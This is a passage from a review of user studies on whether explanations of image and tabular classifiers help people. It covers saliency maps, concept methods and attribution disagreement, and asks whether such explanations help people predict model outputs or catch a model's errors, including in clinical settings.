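| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Similar typical case (prototype) | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Steps to a different decision | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All of these combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results in bold were statistically significant. With 20 comparisons at the 5 per cent level, about one would be significant by chance, so either could be a chance finding. LIME's advantage on the income data is still plausible, because every person in the table is described by the same features. A weight learned from one case may therefore help with the next, whereas an important word in one review may not appear in another.

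The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones improved performance on altered inputs. For example, students rated the combined explanations among the best, though these did not clearly help.

### Knowing where to look

Hase and Bansal's students all made predictions first without explanations and then with them, so practice could have affected the results. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 participants and gave different people different explanations. They set three tasks. The first used a classifier that relied on the background to tell huskies from wolves, like the one in the original LIME study. The second used two families of leaves that non-experts can't easily tell apart, and the third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes that an ordinary image network often confused.

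Participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and saliency maps, then predicted its answers on seven new images without maps. They did this three times. The utility score is their average accuracy divided by the average accuracy of people who studied the same images without maps. For example, people who saw Grad-CAM maps of the huskies and wolves averaged about 82 per cent, compared with 62 per cent without maps, which gives a score of 1.34. Bold marks a significant improvement over no explanation.

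| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map that ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Maps helped with the first two tasks but not with the foxes. Colin and colleagues tested whether the maps' faithfulness explained this, measuring it by deleting the highlighted pixels and recording how far the score fell. Faithfulness did not predict which maps were useful, and the relationship was, if anything, slightly negative. The maps' visual complexity also explained little.

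The researchers favour the explanation that a map shows which regions of an image the classifier uses, but not which features of those regions matter. Snow and grass look different, so knowing that the background matters is enough. Both foxes have ears, so a map that highlights ears doesn't show whether their shape, size or colour decided the matter. The researchers also found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, which supports this explanation.

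This evidence is weaker than it seems, because there were only three tasks and the fox images scored high on similarity with every method. Another difference between the tasks could explain the result. The wolf classifier followed a simple rule that can be learned from 15 examples, while the network that confused the foxes may not have followed a rule that easy to learn.

### Concept explanations on the same test

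If maps fail to help because they don't show what the classifier detects, concept explanations should do better. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested three concept methods on 465 people, using Colin and colleagues' procedure but with images of otters and beavers instead of leaves. Two were established methods, ACE and CRAFT, which find recurring visual patterns in a network's activations.

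VisionLogic, the third, selects the activations in the last layer that are enough to reproduce a prediction. It then blurs parts of the image until one of these activations falls below a threshold, and shows the user the part responsible. It uses Grad-CAM maps of the individual activations to choose which parts to blur, so it is partly an attribution method.

| Method | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Foxes |
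|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

VisionLogic was significantly better than no explanation for huskies and wolves. For otters and beavers, Geng and colleagues report significant gains only over ACE and CRAFT. CRAFT's poor result conflicts with *CRAFT* (2022), which reports that the method was useful in experiments on a benchmark of three human tasks.

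People who saw VisionLogic's explanations correctly predicted the wolf classifier's output about 85 per cent of the time, slightly more often than those who saw Grad-CAM maps in the earlier study. VisionLogic still scored lower, at 1.25 compared with 1.34, because people without explanations also did better in its study, at 68 per cent compared with 62. The scores therefore don't show that Grad-CAM works better. Only a study that randomly assigned people to one method or the other could rank them.

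None of the concept methods helped with the foxes. This is evidence against the idea that concepts supply what maps lack, but it isn't decisive, because all three methods leave users to work out what the highlighted patterns have in common.

### Recognising a wrong prediction

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) designed tasks closer to the one the clinicians faced. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each, using classifiers of birds and everyday objects. When participants saw a single bird prediction with its Grad-CAM map, they believed 72.4 per cent of the correct predictions and 67.2 per cent of the wrong ones.

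In another task, they saw maps for four possible species, without the names, and had to say which species was correct and which one the model had chosen. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

| Grad-CAM maps of birds | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the correct species | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Identified the model's choice | 69.2% | 53.6% |

When the model was wrong, the maps helped people somewhat in guessing which species it had chosen but barely helped them find the right one. An explanation can therefore help people predict a model's output without helping a doctor catch its mistakes.

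Knowing which features a model relies on doesn't show someone correcting it which training records are faulty. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes a study by Bhattacharya and colleagues in which 70 healthcare professionals edited a model's training data and retrained it. Accuracy improved most for those who saw SHAP scores and surrogate rules along with information about the data, and least for those who saw only the scores and rules, though the differences between groups were small.

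Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models in place of human participants. Kenny and colleagues tried 14 models on an adaptation of the retraining task, and only five reliably showed a positive match with the human ranking of explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can bypass the explanation when asked to predict a classifier's output. If a model can work out the likely answer without the explanation, its success doesn't show whether the explanation would help a person.

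### Disagreement between methods

How a clinician interprets the model also depends on which explanation method the developer chose. Dembinsky and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Krishna and colleagues on how different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Developers have no settled rule for choosing a method because there is no agreed measure of faithfulness.

da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, measured the disagreement on networks that detect breast cancer in lymph node tissue. The study compared five types of map on 2,847 image patches in which pathologists had marked the cancer. To measure the overlap between two highlighted areas X and A, it used the Dice coefficient

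2|X ∩ A| / (|X| + |A|)

which is 0 if they share nothing and 1 if they are identical. Average overlap between methods ranged from 0.52, for Grad-CAM and a version of LIME that uses square patches, to 0.71, for Grad-CAM++ (a refinement of Grad-CAM) and a version of LIME that averages several ways of dividing the image.

These figures suggest moderate agreement, but they are hard to interpret without knowing how much of each image the maps highlighted. Two random maps that each covered half the image would have an overlap of about 0.5 on average.

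The best method also depended on the criterion. Grad-CAM++ matched the pathologists' markings most closely on the best-performing network, while SHAP scored highest on faithfulness, again measured by removing the highest-ranked pixels. A match with those markings shows only that a map is plausible. Da Silva recommends Grad-CAM++ for routine work and SHAP where faithfulness matters most. He accepts that a study with pathologists is needed before any use in hospitals.

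Some disagreement between maps is harmless because they answer different questions. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and "Why dog?". Fur texture may separate a husky from a shih-tzu but not a dog from a cat. Users can easily misread an accurate map if they don't know which question it answers.

### Inaccurate explanations and misread ones

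An explanation may fail to help because it describes the classifier wrongly or because people misunderstand an accurate description. Better methods would fix the first problem, while the second calls for clearer presentation or training. Most of these studies can't show which problem occurred. If people can't predict a classifier's decisions from its Grad-CAM maps, either could be the reason, and the same is true of the experiment with captioned photographs.

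*HIVE* can separate them for one model, BagNet, which adds up the evidence in each species' heat map and chooses the species with the highest total. The maps are therefore faithful by design. Participants only had to pick the map with the strongest colours to identify BagNet's choice among four birds. They chose correctly 50.4 per cent of the time when the model was right and 30.0 per cent when it was wrong. Kim, Meister and colleagues think the maps for the leading species looked too similar to tell apart.

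*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes an experiment that used false explanations for ten cases, made by shuffling which contribution belonged to which feature. Clinicians chose an insulin dose first without the AI, then with its recommendation, and then with the false explanation added, without knowing that it was false. Because the recommendation stayed the same in the last two steps, the experiment can show whether a false explanation changes the dose clinicians choose.

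Jabbour's trial falls between these two. The highlighted bones suggest that at least some maps correctly exposed the bias and that clinicians didn't recognize it. But the trial varied the model and whether clinicians saw a map, not whether the map was accurate. It would help to add a group that saw the biased model's predictions with maps from a different model. If those clinicians did just as well as the ones with the real maps, the content of the maps made no difference to their diagnoses.
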